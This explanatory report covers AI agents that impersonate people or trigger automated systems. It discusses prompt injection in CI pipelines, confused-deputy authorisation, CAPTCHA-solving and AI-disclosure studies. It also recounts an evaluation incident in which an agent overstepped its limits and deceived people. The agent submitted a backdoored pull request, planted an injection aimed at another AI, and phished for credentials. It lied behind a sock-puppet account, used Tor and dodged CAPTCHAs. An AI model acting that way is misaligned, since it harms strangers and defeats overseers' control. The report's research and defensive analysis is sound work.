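# AI agents that pose as people or set off other automated systems, and the defences

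## What does it mean for one system to trust a request from another?

An AI agent is a language model with tools and some freedom to use them over many steps, for example to run code or send messages. Agents now work among people and programs that act on requests, such as an administrator who lets an application read company mail or a server that publishes software when a developer asks. These people and programs can't investigate every request from scratch, so they rely on signs of where it came from, such as an account name or a valid key. Trust in automation means letting a system act on a request because of where it seems to come from, without a fresh check.

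An agent can exploit that practice by impersonating a particular person or by presenting itself as human. It can also bypass people and send an automated system a request that the system will act on. The agent may itself trust too easily and follow instructions it reads in a stranger's text.

### Who is asking, what they may do, and whether they meant it

Authentication is how a system checks who is making a request. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the rules on logging in published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as establishing that someone controls the secrets that belong to an account. A correct password therefore doesn't show that a human typed it. An owner who gives a password to an agent has given it a valid login, and according to the guidelines, few technical controls can detect an owner who shares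 a secret willingly.

Authorisation determines what a requester is allowed to do. A volunteer on a software project may propose changes but not publish a release, even if the project is sure of the volunteer's identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), points out that people often conflate authorisation with authentication. Knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may take the requested action on a particular person's behalf.

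The standards have least to offer on intent, that is, whether the person meant this action. Temoshok and colleagues have a rule on "authentication intent", which a login process satisfies by making the user respond to each request, say by pressing a button on a security key. The rule makes it harder for malicious software to use the key without its owner's knowledge. But the button press covers only the login, not what happens afterwards. When NIST asked for comments on agents in early 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) still listed how an agent might "convey the intent of its actions" as an open question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

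Part of the difficulty is that people give agents goals rather than lists of permitted steps. Someone who tells an agent to sort out the support tickets has not said which tickets it may close or whom it may email. The agent infers the steps, and Surapani and colleagues observe that there is no machine-checkable statement of the task to compare them with.

### From a proposed change to a released program

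Suppose a few volunteers maintain a free calendar program, and a stranger notices that it shows the wrong date in leap years. The stranger writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer (a person with the authority to decide) can accept or reject.

The pull request starts a pipeline, often called CI/CD, which is a chain of automated steps that tests, builds and releases software. GitHub, the code-hosting company, describes its own pipeline service as a collection of workflows. Each workflow is a file that lists some steps and names the event, or trigger, that starts them. In the calendar project, the pull request triggers a workflow that builds the program with the stranger's change and runs the tests on a fresh virtual machine. Once a maintainer accepts the change, another workflow builds the finished program and publishes it. A workflow can also add a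 label whenever someone opens an issue, which is a bug report or a suggestion. So a person with no authority over a public project can start some of its workflows by writing to it. The maintainers want this because a test that waited for them would save them little work.

A workflow needs permission to attach a label or publish a release. It gets that permission from a token, a digital credential that lets whoever holds it take certain actions. GitHub issues a token for each job in a workflow and limits its permissions to the project that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job ends, which is after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. These limits matter because someone other than the intended holder may get the token. If the credential is a fixed key, the simplest kind, the receiving service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised program that has the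 same key. Some newer tokens also require the sender to prove possession of a cryptographic key, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it. Surapani and colleagues note that this proof does not show whether a language model chose the action for an authorised purpose.

Suppose a maintainer connects an outside application that drafts release notes from the project's history. OAuth is the standard that lets a user allow one application to act on their account in another without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the standard's next version, sets out the steps. The application sends the maintainer to an authorisation server, in this case the code host's. The maintainer signs in there, so the application never sees the password. The server then shows a consent request, the screen on which a user or administrator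 grants an application its permissions. If the maintainer agrees, the application receives a temporary code, exchanges it for a token, and presents the token each time it fetches the project's history.

Hardt and colleagues explain that an OAuth authorisation server evaluates its policies only when it creates a new token. After that, the service that holds the data can simply validate the token. The token's permissions, which the standard calls scopes, can distinguish reading from writing, but they do not usually record what the task was, which documents it concerned or when it finished. Temoshok and colleagues forbid services to treat a token as a sign that the user is present, since it may stay valid long after the user has left. Hardt and colleagues add that OAuth does not authenticate users, although developers commonly use it as a substitute for a login. Developers therefore already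 confuse the first two checks in ordinary software, even when no agent is involved.

Finally, the maintainers run short of time and add an AI agent to the pipeline to sort incoming pull requests. The stranger's description of the leap-year fix now enters the agent's prompt alongside the maintainers' instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text where an AI system will read it and words it so that the system takes it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's model that scores CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed with a form of query in which the database can never interpret a user's input as an instruction.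 Language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and input, because a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, whoever wrote it. Training and labelling can make injection harder, but David C thinks it may never go away entirely.

The last step of the imaginary calendar project has a real counterpart. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, that put the title and body of each new issue into an agent's prompt. An ordinary script then applied whatever labels the agent returned. A stranger could therefore write an issue that steered the agent's own use of tools or shaped the answer that the script acted on. A wrong label does little damage, but the same arrangement could do much more in a workflow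 that can publish software.

### The confused deputy

These are cases of an older, more general problem called the confused deputy, in which someone without authority gets a program that has it to use it on their behalf. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language. The statistics file was in the compiler's own directory, so the company gave the compiler permission to write to files there. That directory also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named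 it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the company's billing information.

Authentication and authorisation both succeeded. The operating system correctly identified the program making the request, and that program had permission to write in the directory. In Hardy's diagnosis, the problem was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence from the company, and could not specify which one a given request relied on. It should have written statistics on the company's authority and debugging output on the customer's, but the operating system treated it as a single program with the powers of both.

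Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could block debugging output to its own directory, but someone might have a legitimate reason to put output there. It could block writes to the billing file by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when written and became wrong only when the company added the licence, so inspecting the code alone would not have revealed the fault. Tymshare tried a command that let a program declare whose authority it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. Meanwhile, the rule for opening a file grew to include fourteen logical operators.

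Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer gives it one for the output file. A customer without access to the billing records has no capability for them to pass to the compiler. Hardy had a stake in this remedy because his employer had built an operating system, KeyKOS, on the same principle, but his diagnosis of the problem holds independently of that product.

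How well the confused deputy problem describes AI agents depends on who the unauthorised party is, and recent papers differ on this. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses a resource for a user when the agent is permitted to access it but the user is not. In its example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which may open it, answers. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), the unauthorised party is instead an attacker, and injected content causes the agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker's ends: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

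Checking the request against the employee's own permissions would stop the salary leak. It would not protect the calendar project if its agent ran with a maintainer's authority and followed an instruction in a stranger's pull request, because the maintainer is allowed to publish releases. Only the third check, intent, can distinguish a release the maintainer wanted from one the stranger asked for.

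Common software for building agents does not, by default, check the values in each tool call against a policy before the tool runs. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but their designers deliberately leave it to developers to add checks on the values in each call. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant and no added check, a call to redirect payouts to an attacker's account went through LangChain's default route. ScopeGate, a control that Mellafe Zuvic built, refused the same call because the account was not on an approved list that the model could not alter. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to evade it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model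 that adapted to its refusals. However, Mellafe Zuvic was testing their own control, with no real money at stake.

It is less clear whether Hardy's own remedy works for language models. David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be repaired, whereas a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" whose risk engineers can only reduce. The article therefore recommends fixed limits outside the model, and passes on a simple rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. *DelegateGuard* (2026) sets limits in Hardy's spirit by converting the user's authorisation into a grant that covers purpose, operations and destinations. An agent that passes work to another agent can narrow the grant but never widen it. The paper proves that this contains several kinds of abuse, including the growth of authority as agents delegate. It also proves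 that no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what passes through can prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. Unlike Hardy's compiler, which wrote harmless output to the wrong file, an agent with permission to post public comments can leak confidential information to a destination it is allowed to use.

### The threat model

A threat model states which dangers a defence has to address. In the table below, the rows show the source of the behaviour, the columns show its target, and the cells list the main public evidence.

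| Source of the behaviour | People | Automated tools | Consent or approval steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person directs the agent | Experiments on whether agents pass for human and admit to being AI | Cases in which an outsider's request or a changed configuration file sets off a pipeline | Consent-phishing cases |
| Hostile text misleads the agent | Little | Wang and colleagues' survey of workflows; the PromptPwnd and Clinejection cases | Some work on whether human approval stops a misled agent |
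| The agent exceeds its remit while pursuing a task | The AI Security Institute incident | Few public cases | Little |

Wang and colleagues ran an automated analysis of 13,392 workflows that use AI-assisted components and confirmed 496 flaws through which an outsider's text could influence an agent or the steps after it. The figure counts flaws that the researchers judged exploitable under their own assumptions, not attacks. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI-assisted components offered any control over who may trigger them. This somewhat overstates the problem, because the 21 include the widely used components from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's alone appears in 5,212 of the workflows. Even with these components, a project can switch the control off or admit everyone. Attackers' methods are also public. In Clinejection, the security company Snyk traced a path from the text of an issue to the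 unauthorised publication of a software package.

Most evidence about consent steps comes from consent phishing, in which a person approves a malicious application's request for access. These cases are relevant to agents because the consent screen works the same way whether a person or an agent prepared the request.

The bottom row has the fewest entries. The best known is the incident involving the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which an agent posed as people without being told to. The row may be short partly because security researchers usually assume an adversary. Surapani and colleagues list adversaries ranging from careless users and outside attackers to compromised sub-agents and insiders, but they do not include an agent that oversteps with nobody behind it. This omission is harmless for some defences. A check on each call, such as the one Mellafe Zuvic proposes,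 refuses an unauthorised payment whatever led the model to request it. But a defence that works by spotting hostile text gives no protection in the bottom row, where there may be no hostile text to find.

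## Can an AI agent pass for a person, and does it admit to being an AI?

People who receive a message often have little besides the message itself to judge who or what wrote it. An AI agent may pass for a human, pass for a particular human, or deny being an AI when asked. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a model may chat just like a person and still answer honestly when asked what it is.

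The worry that AI agents could pass for people goes back to a safety test that OpenAI reported in 2023, in which GPT-4 got a hired online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a vision impairment.

### Passing for some human

Researchers usually use a Turing test to measure whether an AI can pass for a person. A judge chats by text with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen ran the best-known recent version. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses their transcripts, describes 284 participants who each completed eight five-minute rounds. When Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to play a human character, judges picked it as the human in 73% of its games (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, *Who are you?*, 2026), compared with the 50% expected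 from random guessing.

Those participants were in the United States and chatted in English, and the models passed only with an elaborate prompt from the researchers. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because training data contain less of it and everyday speech differs markedly from the written language. Their 36 participants each questioned another person and ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the same description of the game as the human players and had it write its own prompt, rather than inventing a character for it.

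The researchers had preregistered a prediction that judges would beat chance, but the judges did not. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Thirty-six verdicts are too few to rule out a moderate skill at spotting the machine, but the 178 judgements participants made before their final verdicts were split just as evenly between right and wrong.

The judges' reasons help to explain the result. Half of the judges began with language, and many took slang or a missing comma as the mark of a human. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is always right, judgements based on language scored −0.35, so they were wrong more often than right. Judgements based on memories, tastes and feelings scored 0.14, and those based on the known weaknesses of language models scored 0.29, though this last result fell just short of statistical significance. Judges who relied on memories,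 tastes and feelings ended up less confident, even though this worked better than looking for slang.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could identify AI teammates without being warned, as judges in a Turing test are, that a machine was present. The study had 786 people work by text chat in groups of three on a creative, ethical or analytical task, and some groups included one or two AI agents. Afterwards, participants labelled 32% of the AI teammates and 28% of the human teammates as AI, a difference too small to rule out chance. People who knew more about AI did no better.

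Using the conversations, a statistical model could separate the agents from the humans very accurately. Participants relied on signs such as speed, fluency and a scripted manner, which had little to do with who was human. They did rate the agents slightly lower for humanness, at 5.1 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale. This suggests they noticed a little of the difference, but not enough to change their verdicts.

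In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people, mostly from a university, chatted for a week with two partners they believed were human, one of whom was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of participants and the human 18%. The gap may overstate the agent's advantage, because the two partners recommended different apps on different pretexts and the humans were not professional scammers.

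Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, which can make people feel that they knew all along but does not explain why so many chose correctly. The participants had probably noticed oddities and explained them away until they had a reason to reconsider.

People seem to do better with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%. The statistical model's success in the text study therefore doesn't mean that every AI system can recognise another.

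### Do CAPTCHAs still keep agents out?

In 2025, people were still clearly better than AI agents at solving CAPTCHAs. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, humans scored 93.3% on 225 puzzles of 20 types, while the best agent scored 40%. The gap was already smaller on Google's widely used reCAPTCHA v2. *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, a test by the company Roundtable, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 succeeded only 28% of the time, largely because it reasoned for so long that the challenges timed out.

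By mid-2026 the best agent could solve most simulated CAPTCHAs. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten families of these puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% on clean pages. Its score fell to 79% when distracting content surrounded the puzzle, and to 62% on harder versions of five of the families.

Scores dropped more when Song and colleagues also checked how the agent reached its answer, for example whether its clicks and drags looked plausible. On the eight families that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 45%. Behaviour therefore distinguished agents from people better than answers did. However, the researchers wrote these checks themselves and did not reproduce a commercial service's full defences. Developers have also released stronger models since then.

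*Robot Visions* (2026) reports that a person with no technical skill can now defeat reCAPTCHA with an ordinary AI assistant. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes existing defences as "merely speed bumps" for agents that reason well, and proposes 27 new formats using tasks that people find trivial and models tend to overplan. These may work for a while, but the older puzzles also relied on a gap between what people and programs could do, and that gap has mostly closed.

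A CAPTCHA tests whether a human is present, but it doesn't show whether anyone authorised the request. Even if no model could solve the puzzle, an agent could hire a person to solve it. The same puzzle also blocks an honest assistant whose owner has asked it to book a ticket.

### Passing for a particular person

An impostor usually gains more by imitating someone the recipient trusts, such as a manager or a fellow maintainer. Wellyanto and colleagues devised the Personal Imitation Game to study this. A judge chats by text for up to ten minutes with two players, a person the judge knows and an impostor, and has to pick the real one. The players discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and the rules forbid personal questions that would immediately reveal the impostor.

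People were poor at this even when no machine was involved. Ten groups of three friends played 30 rounds, and the judges chose correctly in 17, which could easily happen by chance.

The researchers then built an imitation of one of the paper's authors, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a decade of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues took part without knowing that an AI was involved. In ten rounds, the system competed against a friend pretending to be him, and the judge took the system for the real man in seven. In 20 further rounds, it competed against the author himself, and the judge chose the author in 13. Chance could explain either result. The second is consistent with judges picking the real man anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time, so the study does not show that the imitation is as convincing as the real man.

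Judges who felt closer to the author did no better than more distant friends in either set of rounds. In the all-human games, the three closest groups had the most extreme results, with judges always wrong in one and always right in the other two. Closeness may help the impostor as much as the judge, but these samples are too small to settle the point. Every judge of the AI system had also known the author for at least two years, so the experiment can't compare friends with strangers. The Individual Turing Test, a study cited by Wellyanto and colleagues, did make that comparison and found that current methods fail against acquaintances and do far better against strangers.

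Several features of the game make it a poor guide to real impersonation, some because they helped the model and others because they hurt it. The rules mostly ruled out questions about shared memories, which a suspicious colleague could ask. The author also had to keep up two chats at once, which may have made him less like himself. On the other hand, the judges knew that one player was an impostor, whereas most people who open a message from a friend are not looking for one. Judges also complained that the model, which was an old one, overused the author's emojis and catchphrases and failed to push back when insulted. A newer model might avoid some of these faults, but an outsider would still need to obtain a comparable archive of messages.

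### What models answer when someone asks

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether the persona from their romance-scam experiment would disclose that it was an AI when asked directly. They ran it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, with instructions to keep up a human identity, and asked each model in five ways whether it was an AI, 20 times each. The models disclosed that they were AIs in 0% of the trials.

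That result concerns a single persona designed to deceive. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, March 2026), a study led by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, put 20 differently worded questions to six text models under 35 sets of instructions. As plain assistants, most of the models disclosed that they were AIs almost every time. When the instructions gave the model a human name, sex and age but didn't mention disclosure, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. Telling the model to stay in character lowered the rate further, and when explicitly told not to reveal that it was an AI, every text model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of trials.

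*RealityTest* (June 2026) is a larger benchmark from the same institute. The researchers first asked 503 people in the UK when they had been unsure whether they were dealing with an AI, and added accounts from Reddit. They sorted the answers into three scenarios. In service automation, an AI helps a customer who may not know what it is. In adversarial deception, someone uses an AI to mislead people, as in a dating or investment scam. In consensual immersion, the user has knowingly chosen an AI companion or role-play, though that awareness may fade. Another 784 people, in five languages, then wrote or spoke what they would say in such a conversation to find out whether they were talking to an AI.

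The main test used only the direct questions, such as whether the other party was a bot. The researchers gave each model a role but no instruction about disclosure. The table gives the estimated probability that each model said it was an AI when asked.

| Developer | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 92.3%; Claude Opus 4.6: 66.0%; Claude Sonnet 4: 51.5% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 85.6%; o4-mini: 28.3%; GPT-4o: 12.6% | GPT-Audio: 56.9%; GPT-Audio-Mini: 48.0% |
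| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2: 55.2% | – |
| Mistral | Voxtral Small: 54.1%; Mistral Large: 7.8% | Voxtral Small: 47.7% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 41.3% | – |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B: 31.3%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 30.5%; Gemini 3 Flash: 22.7%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 12.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 29.8%; Gemini 3 Flash: 12.9%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 10.5% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1: 23.4%; DeepSeek V3: 14.7% | – |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B: 12.5% | – |

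Models disclosed that they were AI in 45% of all graded responses, claimed to be human in 35%, and gave an evasive or unclear answer in the rest.

The disclosure rate varied widely by scenario. In text, it was 17% for dating and 23% for financial scams, but 61% for companions. For customer service, it was 35% to 40% across speech and text. Models therefore disclosed least often where a false answer would do the most harm. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, so a user who gets an evasive reply might get an honest one by rephrasing the question.

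The newer tests give more mixed results than the 0% found in 2025. By default, GPT-5.1 disclosed that it was an AI far more often than the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when the researchers added one sentence forbidding disclosure, the rates for the three best text models and the three best speech models fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% with no assigned role to below 5%.

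### Why an instruction to keep a persona has this effect

The company or person who deploys a model (the operator) normally writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Developers train models to give these instructions high priority and to keep up any character they describe. If the prompt casts the model as a 20-year-old woman called Jane and someone asks whether she is human, the model can stay in character and say yes, or follow its training to be honest and say no. If the prompt also orders the model never to reveal the truth, the model stays in character.

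This may also explain the high rate among companions in *RealityTest*. A prompt for an AI companion can describe the character as an AI, so the honest answer fits the role, whereas the role of a fake suitor on a dating site requires claiming to be human.

The model usually can't check whether the user has agreed to let it pose as a person. An operator could use the same human character in a role-play app, whose customers know they are talking to an AI, or in a scam, whose victims do not. Adding an instruction to disclose doesn't solve the problem. Gausen and colleagues put one at the start of the prompt, but the instruction to conceal still kept the disclosure rate below 25%.

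They recommend training models to let operators change their style and character but not their honesty about being an AI. A separate filter could also detect the question and block a false answer. The jump from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 suggests that training can considerably raise the rate at which models admit to being an AI by default, although nobody in these studies produced a model that still admitted it when directly ordered not to. Anyone who runs their own copy of a model can also retrain it or remove the filter.

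### Should a persona be allowed to claim to be human?

Many people use AI companions and role-play because the character stays consistent, and a reminder every few minutes that they are talking to an AI would spoil the experience. Gausen and colleagues therefore propose that a model may keep its persona but must disclose that it is an AI when someone asks directly. Under their proposal, a model may answer yes when a user asks whether it is their girlfriend or their maths tutor, since it can perform those roles, but it may not say that it is human.

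The main weakness of this rule is that people have to ask. Participants in *RealityTest* were told to find out what they were talking to, yet only 31% of responses included a direct question, and 37% did not probe the other party's identity at all. Direct questions were rarest in the deception scenarios. On a dating site, the question might offend a genuine match. Gausen and colleagues concede that someone with no suspicions has even less reason to ask. They reply that the rule would still force a scammer to risk being asked or put effort into suppressing the answer, although that effort currently amounts to writing one sentence.

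A rule of always disclosing, by a label or an opening statement, would reach people who never ask, but it depends on the operator. A fraudster will leave the label out, and a phone call has no screen to put it on. Neither rule offers much protection against a determined criminal today. Both are mostly useful for legitimate businesses, where most of the uncertainty arises. In *RealityTest*, 277 of the 356 classified experiences involved customer service. A bank's customer has not asked the AI to play a human, so an opening disclosure doesn't override a choice they made. Laws in the EU and California already require some disclosure.

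A persona is easiest to justify when the person on the other end knows about it. That is harder to ensure with the personal agents that Wellyanto and colleagues imagine, such as an assistant that answers email in its owner's style, "with recipients none the wiser". Only the owner has agreed to the imitation, and recipients may act on a message because they think the owner wrote it.

The case for always disclosing is weaker in companion apps, where a user may ask a character whether it is human as part of the story, and disclosure would break the scene. Neither Gausen and colleagues nor *RealityTest* measured how often this happens or how much users mind. But the interruption would last only one reply, while a false answer could mislead someone who had sincerely begun to wonder. On present evidence, the better policy is to disclose at the start wherever people might not know they are talking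 to an AI, and to answer honestly whenever they ask.

Such a policy mainly limits what operators may tell a model to do. The researchers supplied the human persona in all of these disclosure tests, so the results do not show how often an agent would adopt one on its own because it helped with a task.

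## What happened when an agent posed as people without being told to?

In July 2026, an AI agent taking a hacking test at the AI Security Institute (AISI) invented human personas and used them on real people, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The agent decided that it could pass the test by getting malicious code into a stranger's free software. When a bystander objected in public, the agent argued with him from one account and vouched for itself from another.

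### The test

AISI tests agents' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent has to find a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared an existing range with a new one. Seven models made 122 attempts, or runs, in total. Each agent worked unsupervised over many steps in a virtual machine that kept it away from AISI's other systems.

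AISI gave the agents open internet access, mainly so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking in their products. Evaluators commonly do both to find out the most a model can do. The internet access meant that the agents could reach real people without breaking out of the test environment, and AISI found no sign that any of them tried to break out.

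### The attack on myNetwork

The most serious run used Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how the agent searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and found a project whose name matched a word from the fictional setting. That led it to a developer whose email domain also appeared in records on the agent's own machine. The agent mistook this coincidence for a connection, although the developers and their projects had nothing to do with AISI. It planned to get malicious code into the developer's software, wait for an automatic update to install that software inside the range, and take over the machine.

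The agent submitted a pull request to myNetwork, a free network-scanning program. The request combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code. This was a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with a program to reach its users. If the maintainer had accepted the change, the code could have reached anyone developing myNetwork and, through the project's release workflow, anyone who later downloaded it.

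In one run, the agent also looked for ways around the maintainer's decision. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), it filed a bug report on another of the developer's projects, with a hidden prompt injection meant for the developer's AI coding assistant. It also emailed malicious files to two developers to try to steal the credentials it needed to accept the pull request itself. The programmer Simon Willison's blog, which reproduces parts of AISI's technical report, adds that the agent left a fake automated notice telling the next AI agent that the maintainer had approved the change (Willison, 2026).

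Reuters (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas with no role in the project, found the pull request while looking for projects to help with. He posted a warning that it contained malware. The agent denied it and rewrote the history of its change to remove the evidence. SC Media adds that at one point the agent said it had left the code in by accident after private testing. A second account then joined the discussion, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany who used the program and had reviewed the change. Willison quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning in which it planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment, so that the two accounts would not look coordinated.

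Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer agreed with him and closed the pull request.

Demir had thought the accounts belonged to people, partly because he did not think an AI could lie to developers like that. A rule that an AI must identify itself when asked would not have helped him, since he had no reason to ask. The deception relied on the assumption that a second account represents an independent opinion. GitHub later suspended the fake accounts, but that doesn't stop other people or agents from opening new ones. The Hacker News reports that GitHub's CAPTCHA blocked the agent's first attempts to register, until the agent found a route on which no puzzle appeared.

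### How AISI found out

AISI learned of this on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff reviewed the run, found the pull request, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

By then the unsanctioned activity had gone on for up to three days. General-purpose monitoring caught it, and AISI did not monitor the agents' actions in real time. The alert might have come much later if the agent had used only the ordinary internet connection it already had.

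AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant. Some actions did have a limited effect. When a suspicious outsider tested the code from the bug report in an isolated environment, the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

AISI has since reported that it is changing its tests to add finer controls on what agents can reach, real-time monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

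The exchange on GitHub took place, and Reuters checked Demir's account against archived messages and emails from the time. Some commentators wondered whether such incidents were stunts to advertise powerful models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### How often did it happen?

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. Most came from one model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
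|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

Most of the nine runs involved something less serious than the attack on myNetwork, so they don't show that Mythos 5 deceives people a fifth of the time. Seven of the 17 unsanctioned actions happened in the myNetwork run, according to a reader's summary of the technical report, posted under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Those in other runs included setting up malicious code projects, appealing against an account suspension and sharing accounts.

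The conditions were also far from ordinary use. AISI had told the agents to break into a network, removed the filters that would normally block hacking, and given some of them a task that seemed impossible. The 21% figure might be far too high for everyday work such as sorting support tickets, and the test can't show by how much.

The runs were also not independent of one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. CyberScoop reports OpenAI's account of the two actions by its model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model tried to recover accounts using GitHub tokens that another agent had left behind. The other involved a server holding malicious code, and OpenAI says that set-up did not work. Without the tokens, the single GPT-5.6 Sol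 run might have had only one counted action, or none.

Nine cases in 43 Mythos 5 runs would be consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35% if the runs had been independent. Some agents built on what others had done, so the real uncertainty is wider. The Hacker News notes that AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions, so the difference between their results is also hard to interpret.

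### Why did the agent do it?

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent had a hard goal and kept looking for ways to reach it, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. The test's instructions encouraged this persistence to some extent. The same reader's summary quotes a line telling agents not to give up but to try other methods if their first approach failed. None of the Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions found the hidden data.

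AISI made the task even harder by mistake. In some runs, it gave agents on the new, more difficult range the instructions for the old one, and they wrongly concluded that the task had no solution within its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more "transgressive" problem-solving. This is plausible, but some agents behaved this way even with the correct instructions, so the mistake may have made the behaviour more common without being necessary for it.

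The agents' permissions are less clear. AISI says it did not specifically tell them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access) or to stay off the open internet, because it had not thought models with safety training would need such instructions. But OpenAI said both of its agent's actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade, according to Shepparton News. Both statements could be true if the prompt set some limits on internet use but did not mention deception. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who read the published prompt, thinks the models found loopholes in the rules without breaking them.

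Schneier's reading fits an agent that treats anything not forbidden as allowed, but it is less convincing as a defence of the agent's conduct. A human security tester whose instructions did not mention strangers would still know not to send them malware, and developers try to train models to behave the same way. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets, but access alone does not explain why nine of the ten runs involved the same model. All seven models had internet access, and five of them produced no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, though some of those five may have been less capable.

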